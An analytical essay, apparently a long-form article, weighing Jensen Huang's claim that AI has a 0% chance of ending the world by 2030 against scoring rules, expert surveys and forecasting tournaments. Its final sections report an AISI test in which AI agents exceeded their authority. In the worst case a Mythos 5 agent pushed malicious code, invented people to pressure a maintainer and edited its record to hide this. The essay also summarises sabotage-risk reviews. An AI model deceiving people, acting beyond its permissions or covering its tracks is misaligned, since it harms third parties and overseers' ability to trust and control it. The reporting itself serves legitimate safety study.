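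Other statisticians think the logarithmic score goes too far in the opposite direction. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) mentions this criticism but still recommends the logarithmic score for seasonal forecasts of drought in Britain, a rare event. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends it to anyone who needs to tell very low probabilities from extremely low ones. Earthquake forecasters need to, because rounding a low probability to zero can discard a warning. Serafini and colleagues chose 1 in 1,000 for one of their examples because it was close to the estimated chance of a strong earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck there in 2009.

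One way to avoid the infinite penalty is to set a floor, for instance by treating every probability below 1 in 1,000 as 1 in 1,000. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training AI models to forecast events, shows that the score is then no longer proper. Someone who believed the chance was 1 in 10,000 would do slightly better by announcing 0%, because the score would be the same if the event happened and a little higher if it did not. Public debate may similarly reward speakers who round a small risk down to zero, because they sound more confident and are no worse off unless the disaster occurs.

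### What survival to 2031 would show

If everyone died, nobody would be left to score the forecast, so survival is the only outcome anyone could ever report. Huang's supporters may well report it on 1 January 2031, but it would be very weak evidence that zero was the right figure.

A 0% forecast gives survival a probability of 100%, and a 3% forecast gives it 97%, so survival would favour Huang's forecast by a factor of only about 1.03. Someone who had given each forecast a 50% chance of being right would then give Huang's about 50.8%. It would take nearly a hundred independent forecasts of this kind, with no catastrophe in any of them, to favour the 0% forecasts by 20 to 1.

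Survival would be stronger evidence against someone who had predicted a higher chance of catastrophe. Surviving through 2030 is twice as likely if the chance of catastrophe is 0% than if it is 50%, and it would refute anyone who had been certain of catastrophe. Events before 2031 could also provide better evidence than survival alone. If AI systems became far more capable and researchers found reliable ways to control them, Huang's optimism would look much better founded. It would look worse if the systems kept escaping from their tests, even with everyone still alive.

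### When it is reasonable to call a risk zero

In ordinary life, people say "zero" about risks they consider too small to act on, and usually nobody is misled. A host who says there is no chance of rain at a garden party means that rain is too unlikely for him to hire a tent, not that it is impossible.

Whether that is sensible depends on how much he could lose. A common test is the expected loss, which is the probability of the bad outcome multiplied by the loss it would cause. If there is a 1% chance of rain and rain would do £500 of damage, the expected loss is £5, so a £200 tent is not worth buying.

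The same calculation gives a very different answer for extinction. About 8 billion people are alive, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing them all has an expected loss of about 800,000 lives. That figure averages a 9,999 in 10,000 chance that nobody dies with a 1 in 10,000 chance that everybody does. It also leaves out everyone who would have been born later. At 0.5%, the upper limit of what rounds to 0%, the expected loss is 40 million lives. Rounding to zero, which is harmless for a garden party, can therefore hide a large expected loss when the risk is extinction.

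Whether a policy is justified depends on how much it would reduce the risk and what harm it would do, so a large expected loss is not enough by itself to justify one. Suppose a safety rule cut the chance of extinction from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. On average, it would save 400,000 lives. If it also delayed new medicines and 500,000 people died as a result, it would cause more deaths than it prevented on average. Someone who believes, as Huang does, that slowing AI would be very harmful can accept that the risk is above zero and still oppose a given restriction.

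Many people distrust this way of reasoning because it seems to justify basing policy on any risk, however unlikely. If Cromwell's rule forbids assigning a probability of zero, then every frightening story has some chance of being true, and whoever tells it can make the loss as large as they like. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary mugger who has no weapon but promises his victim an astronomical reward for a wallet. If the reward is big enough, handing over the wallet looks worthwhile even though the mugger is very unlikely to keep his promise.

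The objection is a good one against unsupported scenarios. For many of these, an equally unsupported scenario favors the opposite conclusion. AI might cause an extinction that caution would have prevented, or caution might delay the AI that would have stopped a deadly pandemic. Without a reason to think one is more likely, the two roughly cancel out, and only evidence can justify giving one more weight.

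Cromwell's rule is also less demanding than the objection implies. It forbids a probability of zero but allows 1 in a trillion. At that probability, the expected loss among people now alive is less than a hundredth of one life, which a government could reasonably ignore. Huang could have given a number that small and still dismissed the danger in practice, although he would have needed a reason for such extraordinary confidence. The objection is harder to answer for people who also count the trillions who might live in future, because the possible loss is then so large that even a tiny probability seems to matter. Some philosophers respond by ignoring all probabilities below a cut-off, but they have trouble justifying where they set it.

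A chance of 1 in 10,000 is large enough to act on. Americans have roughly that chance of dying on the roads in a given year, and governments require seat belts because of it. Hubinger's figure for the next decade, more than 10%, is at least a thousand times larger. Anyone who dismisses it has to argue that the estimate is wrong, since almost nobody thinks a real 10% chance of extinction would be too small to act on.

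## How zero compares with published estimates

The best-known estimates of AI risk are much higher than 0%, but hardly any of them concern 2030. Among the people whose percentages circulated in September 2026, only Hubinger gave a deadline, and it falls nearly six years after the end of 2030. Most of the others also did not say exactly what outcome they were predicting. A few studies have asked forecasters about extinction by 2030, which is much closer to Huang's claim, and the typical answers were far below 1%.

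### Estimates by prominent people

Shortly after Coxon resigned, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* cited Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%. It also reported that Geoffrey Hinton put the chance of human extinction at 10% to 20% and that Elon Musk had given estimates as high as 20%. But Scribner, also writing for Axios, reported Hinton's range as the chance of societal collapse. Many people could survive a collapse, so it is unclear how likely Hinton thinks extinction is.

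Dario Amodei's figure is vaguer still. Asked for his p(doom) at an Axios event in Washington in 2025, Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they would go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI*. These add up to 100%, leaving no room for a middling outcome, so he was probably describing his general outlook rather than a calculation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate, in which Amodei gave a 10% to 25% chance of something going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". The same paper quotes Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, who in 2023 gave a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". Both men's estimates could include disasters that most people would survive.

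Yann LeCun, who developed the methods behind modern AI with Hinton and Bengio, is the best-known sceptic. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate as below 0.01%. Its sources for the list include Wikipedia and PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, and its figure for Musk, 10% to 30%, does not match the Axios figure. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes LeCun's estimate as "effectively zero" and contrasts it with computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99%.

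| Person | Estimate | Event | Deadline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99% | existential catastrophe | none given | *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 2025 |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given | Axios, 2025 |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | none given | *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, quoting him from 2023 |
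| Elon Musk | up to 20% | p(doom), undefined | none given | Axios, 2025 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | extinction or societal collapse, depending on the report | none given | Axios and Scribner, 2026 |
| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | extinction | September 2036 | Axios, 2026 |
| Yann LeCun | below 0.01% | p(doom), undefined | none given | *The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025 |
| Jensen Huang | 0% | "the end of the world" | 2030 | CBS News interview, 2026 |

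LeCun's estimate is the closest to Huang's. If it covers all future years, his estimate for the period up to 2030 must be even lower.

### Converting an estimate to 2030

Hubinger's estimate can be compared with Huang's only by assuming something about how the risk is spread over the decade. He said more than 10%, but exactly 10% keeps the arithmetic simple. Suppose the risk is the same every year. The chance of surviving all ten years is 0.9, so the chance of surviving *t* years is 0.9 raised to the power *t*/10, and

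chance of extinction within *t* years = 1 − 0.9^(*t*/10)

The end of 2029 was about 3.3 years away when Hubinger posted, which gives 3.4%. The end of 2030 was about 4.3 years away, which gives 4.4%.

A constant risk does not fit Hubinger's own view very well, since he is mainly worried about future models. Suppose instead that the yearly risk starts at zero and climbs steadily. The accumulated danger then grows with the square of the time that has passed:

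chance of extinction within *t* years = 1 − 0.9^((*t*/10)²)

This gives 1.1% by the end of 2029 and 1.9% by the end of 2030. If the annual risk doubled every year, about half of the decade's risk would fall in its final year, and the chance by the end of 2030 would be about 0.2%. All three patterns are consistent with a 10% chance over the decade.

The danger might also come early. If AI systems began improving themselves in 2027, the next few years could be the most dangerous, and people who got through them might have learned to control the technology. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes forecasts from the site Metaculus in which the median date for an AI catastrophe was between 2035 and 2037, but the most likely individual years were 2027 to 2030. Someone who estimated the total risk at 10%, with half of it before the end of 2030, would estimate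 a 5% chance of catastrophe in Huang's period.

Another Metaculus question, *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022), is about when the last human would die if that happened. The 66 forecasters who answered gave a median date of March 2046 and a one in four chance of a date before late November 2032. Someone who accepted this timing and put the chance of extinction from AI before 2300 at 10% would therefore give a 2.5% chance of it happening by late November 2032, and somewhat less by the end of 2030.

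An estimate without a deadline can't be converted into a risk by the end of 2030. If Amodei's 25% covered the ten years from September 2026, and the yearly risk were constant, the risk by the end of 2030 would be about 12%. If the 25% covered the next hundred years, that figure would be about 1.2%.

### A tournament that asked about 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 and published the results in 2023. The 169 participants were subject experts and superforecasters, people who had made unusually accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, mostly on short-term questions about politics and economics. They made their own forecasts, then worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. The institute paid prizes for good arguments as well as for accuracy.

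Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives each group's median forecast. Eighty-eight superforecasters and about 30 AI experts answered the AI questions. The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
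| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2030 was one in a million, and the AI experts' was one in 5,000. All four figures for 2030 would round to 0%. The superforecasters thought disasters without a human cause were four times as likely as AI to wipe out humanity by 2030, although they considered AI by far the greater threat by 2100. They put the chance of extinction by 2030 from any cause at 0.01%, which is the better comparison for anyone who takes Huang's sentence literally.

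Individual forecasts varied widely around the medians. In the comments under *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, a member of the tournament's team said that superforecasters' early answers to the 2030 question ranged from 0%, the same as Huang's, to 21.9%. One reader wondered whether the zeros had been rounded.

Much of the argument in the tournament was about whether a hostile AI could kill everyone. Sceptics pointed out that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to hunt them down. They also expected people to fight back. The other side listed several possible methods, including engineered diseases and attacks on supply chains, and argued that an AI would need to succeed only once. The point about remote populations is stronger for 2030 than for 2100, because an AI with decades to act could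 reach people it could not reach in four years.

The superforecasters' very low figure also depended on their expecting slow progress in AI. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They gave only a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence existed. In a survey after the tournament, which defined it as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, they gave a 13% chance that it would arrive by 2070. When Hadshar and the institute asked them to assume that it would, their median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. If AI is moving much faster than the superforecasters expected, the figure for 2030 should be higher too, though their answers suggest a few times higher rather than thousands of times.

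Some evidence suggests that the superforecasters expected too little progress in AI. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, they gave an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that later happened, while the experts gave 24.6%. This comparison favors anyone who gave high probabilities to everything, because it leaves out the advances that did not happen. Still, AI's achievements surprised both groups, and surprised the superforecasters more.

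Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 today, so on the long-range questions the institute rewarded participants for predicting what the other participants would say. Those who did this best tended to give lower risks. Among the AI experts, the top fifth put extinction by 2030 at 0.0003%, close to the superforecasters' figure, but that group had only five people. Hadshar also cautions that superforecasters did well mainly by guessing the views of other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts together.

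In a follow-up project, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI, and months of discussion did not bring the two sides together. The worried group, all of them subject experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Not all skilled forecasters side with the sceptics. A commenter on *Summary of posts* noted that Samotsvety, a small forecasting team, had put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. A takeover need not kill anyone, so this figure is not directly comparable with the tournament's 2.13% for a catastrophe, but the different definitions are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

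### How the wording changed researchers' answers

The research group AI Impacts found higher numbers when it surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

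The researchers randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first version asked how likely future AI advances were to cause this, and the median answer was 5%. The second asked how likely people's inability to control advanced AI was to cause it, and the median was 10%. The third was the same as the first but set a limit of 100 years, and the median was also 5%.

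These answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a forum post, uses this result to argue that such forecasts look suspect. No respondent contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version. But naming a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine, and that was enough to double the median.

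The 100-year limit left the median unchanged and lowered the mean only from 16.2% to 14.4%. Respondents may have thought that any AI catastrophe would come within a century. They may also have chosen a number to express how worried they were and paid little attention to the date. If so, converting their answers into estimates for 2030 makes them look more precise than they were.

A 5% chance over the century from autumn 2023 comes to about 0.4% by the end of 2030 if the yearly risk is constant, and about 0.03% if it rises steadily from zero. Both figures include permanent disempowerment, so the chance of extinction alone would be lower.

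Respondents also disagreed far more than the medians suggest. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers to the first version ran from 0% to 70%. At least one researcher in twenty therefore gave an answer of about zero with no deadline, which goes further than Huang's claim about 2030.

Only 15% of the people invited took part, and critics suspected that worried researchers were more likely to reply. Grace answers this fairly well in *FAQ*. The invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same 5% median as everyone else. The objection that people are bad at estimating small probabilities is harder to answer. Grace and colleagues themselves cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk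 from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. The graduates gave much lower numbers after seeing the odds of other rare events. AI researchers have more practice with numbers, but they saw no such examples.

### What experts said in 2025 and 2026

AI has changed a great deal since those studies. The most useful recent figures for 2030 come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate answers for two scenarios. If AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance by 2030 at 0.08%. If AI can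 match or surpass the best humans at both intellectual and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert puts it at 1%.

The experts' overall estimate presumably lies between their figures for slow and rapid progress. The rapid scenario is very demanding. AI could transform research and programming by 2030 and still fall short of it because it couldn't do a plumber's job as well as the best plumber. By 2100, the experts' figures are 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress.

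The 2022 tournament used the same threshold for a catastrophe, and its AI experts put the chance of one at 0.35% by 2030 and 12% by 2100. The 2026 figures are no higher overall, despite four years of rapid progress. The comparison is rough because the two panels had different members and the 2026 panel was forecasting a much shorter period before 2030. Still, it suggests that experts a few months before September 2026 did not typically share that month's alarm. Some panellists expected smaller disasters to force governments to act before one could kill a tenth of humanity, which is similar to Huang's belief that people would stop in time.

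The same experts thought smaller disasters were much more likely. Their median estimate was a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. If such an event occurred, they gave a one in four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 15% chance of such an event by 2031.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025, in which experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revised their answers. The 272 participants considered 24 kinds of AI risk over the following five years. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments took no new precautions. The figure for dangerous capabilities, such as deception and skill at hacking, was 21.5%.

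Saeri and colleagues counted more than a million deaths, or more than $100 billion in losses, as catastrophic. They also counted civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The botnet attack that Amodei feared, with losses in the hundreds of billions, would qualify even if nobody died. A million people are about one eight-thousandth of humanity, so a headline that presented the result as a one in five chance of doom by 2030 would be misleading. The figures are also averages, which a few very worried participants can raise, whereas the tournament and the 2026 panel reported medians.

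Other recent surveys have drawn on people with a special interest in the subject. Before a public event at Harvard about AI risk, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at about 50%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who attend such an event are likely to be more worried than average, and the organisers had also changed the AI Impacts question slightly. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, three-quarters of a group made up largely of junior AI professionals gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes like extinction. Their opinions deserve some weight because their median forecasts of AI's progress at research tasks in 2025 were mostly accurate, but predicting next year's test scores is very different from predicting extinction.

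In November 2026, Kauk put the first AI Impacts question, which had no deadline, to 241 AI language models. Their median estimate was 10%, and 90% of their estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the human researchers'. Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating what people have written rather than making independent judgements, so their agreement adds little to the human estimates.

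Prediction markets, where people bet on events, work badly for extinction, even though traders normally lose money if they exaggerate. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, on LessWrong, explains that people who bet on extinction can never collect their winnings, while those who bet against it must wait years for a small return. The resulting prices behave more like opinion polls.

### How far Huang is from each group

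Huang's 0% is very close to the typical superforecaster's estimate of one in a million for extinction by 2030, and 0.02 percentage points below the estimate from the tournament's AI experts. The 2026 panel did not publish an estimate for extinction, but it must be below the panel's 0.08% to 1% for a catastrophe. In the tournament, the experts thought extinction by 2030 was about one-seventeenth as likely as a catastrophe. If the same ratio held in 2026, the chance of extinction would be between about 0.005% and 0.06%.

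For 2030, Hubinger is further from these groups than Huang is, though a reader who saw only the September headlines would have thought Huang was the outlier. Even if the risk climbs steadily, Hubinger's 10% implies 1.9% by the end of 2030, nearly a hundred times the tournament experts' figure. If the risk is constant, it implies 4.4%, more than two hundred times their figure. Hubinger works on the problem at a frontier lab and has seen four more years of progress than the tournament's participants had, so he may know something they did not.

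Most forecasts that specify a date would support a claim of "well under 1%" by 2030, but there would be much less support for that claim with a later deadline. The tournament's AI experts thought extinction by 2100 was 150 times as likely as extinction by 2030, and the superforecasters thought it was 3,800 times as likely. Both groups could agree with Huang about 2030, to the nearest percentage point, and still regard AI as the most likely cause of human extinction this century. Huang did not give CBS a figure for any year after 2030.

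## Whether forecasts of AI catastrophe are scientific

Huang told CBS that predictions of human extinction had no grounding in science, but he doesn't explain why in the published quotations. He said more three days after the broadcast, on the *New York Times* podcast "The Ezra Klein Show". When Klein raised Geoffrey Hinton's estimate, Huang said that it rested on no research and that an opinion isn't scientific just because a scientist holds it. He also said that people who make such predictions have a "horrible" record and that the predictions do harm.

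### Hinton's "wild guess"

Huang was largely right that Hinton's number is not scientific, and Hinton had already conceded as much. Scribner noted that Hinton told CNN in August that estimates like his were a "wild guess", because there was not enough evidence to calculate precise probabilities. On the BBC programme Newsnight on 9 September, Hinton said that 10% seemed a reasonable figure but that nobody knew how to work out a proper one, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026). He added that it would be silly to say the chance was only 1%, but if nobody knows how to estimate the risk, it is hard to see how he can rule that out.

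Hinton replied to Huang in an interview that the *Guardian* published on 13 October. Constantin (2026), in *'We're creating alien beings'*, reports that Hinton denied predicting anything specific and said he was pointing to a serious risk. He said nobody would board a bus after hearing that it had a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison explains why a 10% risk would matter, but Huang's complaint was about where the 10% came from. Hinton has relevant expertise, so his worry deserves attention, but he is judging a new kind of technology and his percentage is not a measurement. According to 冷眸, Hinton himself said that he gave a number to show that the risk was serious, and that nobody knew how serious.

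An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of crashing this year because millions of similar drivers have been on the roads before. Nobody has such a record for machines more intelligent than people. Researchers can still study the steps that a catastrophe would require. They can test whether models break rules to reach a goal, whether they can tell a test from real use, and whether engineers can contain them. These are ordinary experiments that other people can check. But no accepted method turns the results into a probability of extinction, so the last step of any estimate is a judgement. Huang's charge that there is no research is fair when applied to the 10% figure, but researchers do study the concern behind it.

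Hinton also has a theory of how the danger would arise. He says that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", even if nobody intends harm (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). A subgoal is a step that an AI system works out for itself towards a goal it was given. If people are likely to interfere with that goal, removing them could become a subgoal. Amodei thought a similar argument too vague to count as proof, but researchers can at least look for early stages of the behaviour it describes.

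Huang replied that AI is software with an objective and has no will of its own, according to 董's account of the Klein interview, *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火*. That doesn't answer Hinton's point, because a system needs only an objective to produce harmful subgoals.

### Predictions that failed and predictions that came true

Huang said of Hinton, "All of his predictions have been wrong." Dina reported that his example was Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists. At the time, Hinton expected AI to read scans better than radiologists within five years, or possibly ten. A decade later hospitals still want radiologists, and Huang told Klein that demand for them had grown. He said that reading scans is one of a radiologist's tasks, not the purpose of the job. He said AI helped radiologists get through more cases, which earned hospitals more money and gave them a reason to hire.

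The advice was bad, and it is a warning about Hinton's judgement. He focused on what a program could do with an image and gave too little weight to the rest of a hospital's work. Someone predicting extinction by 2030 could make the same mistake by assuming that AI will soon do in the world whatever it can do on a computer. Still, Hinton's failed prediction was about employment, and one failure doesn't show that all his predictions were wrong.

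Some of Hinton's warnings have held up much better. He told the *Guardian* that people dismissed rogue AI agents learning to communicate with one another as science fiction a few years ago, "and it's all happened". The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit that description, although they did not take over anything on the scale he fears.

Hinton has also been wrong in the opposite direction, underestimating the speed of AI progress as the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did. On Newsnight he said that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, later changed that to 10 to 20 years, and now thought it might be 10 years or less. People who predict the end of the world usually postpone the date when it passes. Hinton has made his earlier, which doesn't make him right but does mean his forecast can be checked sooner.

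Nobody can yet score the forecasts of extinction, because none has reached a deadline. The "horrible" record Huang described is therefore one of predictions about jobs and technology, made by some of the same people. It is a reason to trust those people less, but it is weak evidence about extinction.

### When a missed date counts against a warning

Hinton's warning is conditional. In August, *Engineer Who Helped Create AI Says 'We're Toast'* (Oliveto, 2026) reported him as saying that people were "toast" if AI became smarter than they are. If AI is still less capable than people in 2030, anyone who predicted superhuman AI by then will have been wrong about the date, but the claim about what superhuman AI would do will remain untested.

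It would be different if AI clearly overtook people and nothing terrible happened. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that superhuman AI is dangerous by nature, and that a dangerous kind would have an even chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. That comes to a 20% chance of catastrophe in those five years. If the five years pass safely, Bayes' rule lowers the 40% to 25%:

0.4 × 0.5 ÷ (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6) = 0.25

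Five more safe years would lower it to about 14%. So safe years can be evidence against the warning, but only after AI has reached the level at which the danger is supposed to begin.

Huang could fairly object that a warning about smarter-than-human AI is too easy to protect from contrary evidence. Whenever AI passes a milestone harmlessly, a pessimist can say that it was not yet smarter than people. Pessimists could prevent this by naming the milestone in advance, such as AI that can do all of a frontier lab's research without human help. Few of the prominent people who give percentage odds of catastrophe have done so.

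### Whether the predictions do harm

Scribner reported Huang's claim that talk of doom could scare young people away from college because they would expect AI to eliminate their jobs. Huang added that alarmists were wrong to assume they were "doing a social good". He had complained more broadly on the No Priors podcast that "very well-respected people" had done "a lot of damage" with an end-of-the-world narrative, according to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Nvidia CEO, Jensen Huang*. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’* that Huang spoke to Klein as the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were warning the United Nations about AI's risks to humanity.

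Huang has a reasonable case that people should consider whether a prediction will upset others before announcing it, though this has no bearing on whether the prediction is true. Anyone whose guess will frighten millions of people ought to make clear that it is a guess. Hinton did so on CNN and the BBC, but more people hear the percentage than the caveat. The radiologists are a better example than the college students, since any student who took Hinton's advice in 2016 gave up a career that turned out to be in demand.

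The college example concerns fear of unemployment, not extinction, and the published accounts of the interview give no figures on how many students have been put off. Huang was himself forecasting how people would behave. Silence could also do harm, because if the risk is real, keeping quiet about it makes it less likely that anyone will prevent it.

### Whether 0% passes the same test

Huang asked Klein's listeners to be "evidence based" and "scientific", but his own 0% meets that standard no better than Hinton's 10%. Neither man has published a calculation, and neither running a chip company nor being a scientist makes an opinion scientific. If there is too little evidence to justify an estimate of 10%, there is also too little to justify certainty that the risk is zero.

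Nor can he rely on the fact that AI has never caused such a catastrophe. If *n* comparable years have passed without one, a standard statistical formula gives the highest yearly risk that is still compatible with that record at 95% confidence:

highest compatible yearly risk = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Huang spoke to Klein nearly four years after the release of ChatGPT. For *n* = 4, the formula gives an upper limit of 53%, so the safe years rule out almost nothing. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 safe years. The years are also not really comparable, because the models keep getting more capable.

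Huang could reply that the burden of proof lies with whoever predicts a catastrophe. Scientists don't assign a probability to every danger somebody can imagine, and they generally expect strong evidence for a surprising claim. That is a good reason to disregard an unsupported estimate, but a 0% chance is also an estimate and needs its own evidence. Huang could quite easily defend the weaker claim that nobody has shown a catastrophe to be likely.

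Huang does not object to forecasting in general. In the interview where he said "Enough predictions", he also predicted that the supply of AI computing would not overtake demand in the next two or three years, and that the computing needed might grow a billionfold, according to 董. He knows the chip business very well, and these forecasts may prove correct, but like Hinton's, they combine some evidence with a great deal of expert judgement.

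### The attack on a real software project

Evidence that engineers can keep AI under control would better support Huang's position. Much of his conversation with Klein was about the Hugging Face attack. Dina reported that Huang saw two engineering problems in it. One was containment, which means isolating the agents during tests. The other was alignment, which he believes developers achieve by telling an AI system what it must not do in pursuit of a goal. An incident in Britain that July is relevant to both problems.

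The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was running a hacking exercise in which AI agents had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. To see the most that the models could do, its staff had left the internet connected and switched off the developers' misuse filters. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual traffic and stopped the tests within about an hour. Staff reviewed all 122 runs and found that in ten of them an agent had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

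| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project unrelated to the exercise. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Separately, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it had left.

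Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI concluded that it did so to complete the exercise, which is a small, real example of the harmful subgoals that Hinton worries about. The agent showed no sign of seeking power or of trying to hurt people for its own sake. It also failed, but AISI said that in several cases it failed only narrowly, because a person was alert, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

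Huang can point to AISI's mistakes. It had no system for watching the agents as they worked, and in some runs a faulty instruction led the agent to treat the exercise as unsolvable by legitimate means. AISI has since tightened its controls, much as Huang would advise. But the faulty instruction only partly explains the misconduct, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. TechRadar had agreed with Huang that AI systems were too primitive and too dependent on human help for people to lose control of them. In this case the misconduct went on for up to three days before anyone noticed, though staff then stopped it easily.

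His account of alignment holds up less well, because telling a model where the limits are is evidently not always enough to make it respect them. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often argued, on weak grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. In a separate account of the same work, AISI (2026) reported that telling the model its target was a real and unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks.

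It is much less clear how common such behaviour is outside tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the company's publicly released models have safeguards that AISI had switched off. The company had earlier found four other incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests, and had then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found those four again and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, though many of the records came from settings where a model had no chance to attack anyone. In April, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) had reported no confirmed sabotage of research by any of four frontier models, but that result did not rule out bad behaviour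 in a different kind of test three months later.

The July incident makes one step towards loss of control by 2030 more credible, because an AI system deceived strangers in pursuit of a goal. It doesn't show how likely the remaining steps are. The agent could not get past one careful volunteer, so it was very far from being able to kill everyone.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's models

Anthropic publishes regular assessments of whether its own models could cause a catastrophe. These are closer to what Huang asked for than any p(doom), because they divide the question into claims others can examine. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from misaligned behaviour in the models the company had deployed by the summer of 2025 as "very low, but not fully negligible". One of the report's two internal reviewers was Evan Hubinger, whose warning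 a year later was about future models. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low".

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the new assessment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or on its success in training the models to behave well. They thought the company's evidence was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but METR said that nothing was removed and that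 the conclusions did not change.

The best evidence for Huang comes from METR, an outside group that takes the danger seriously. It looked for signs that existing AI could cause a catastrophe and judged the risk low. However, a model that is safe because it is weak becomes less safe as it improves, and every frontier lab is trying to improve its models. If METR had found the models safe because they were well aligned, there would be more reason to expect their successors to be safe too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

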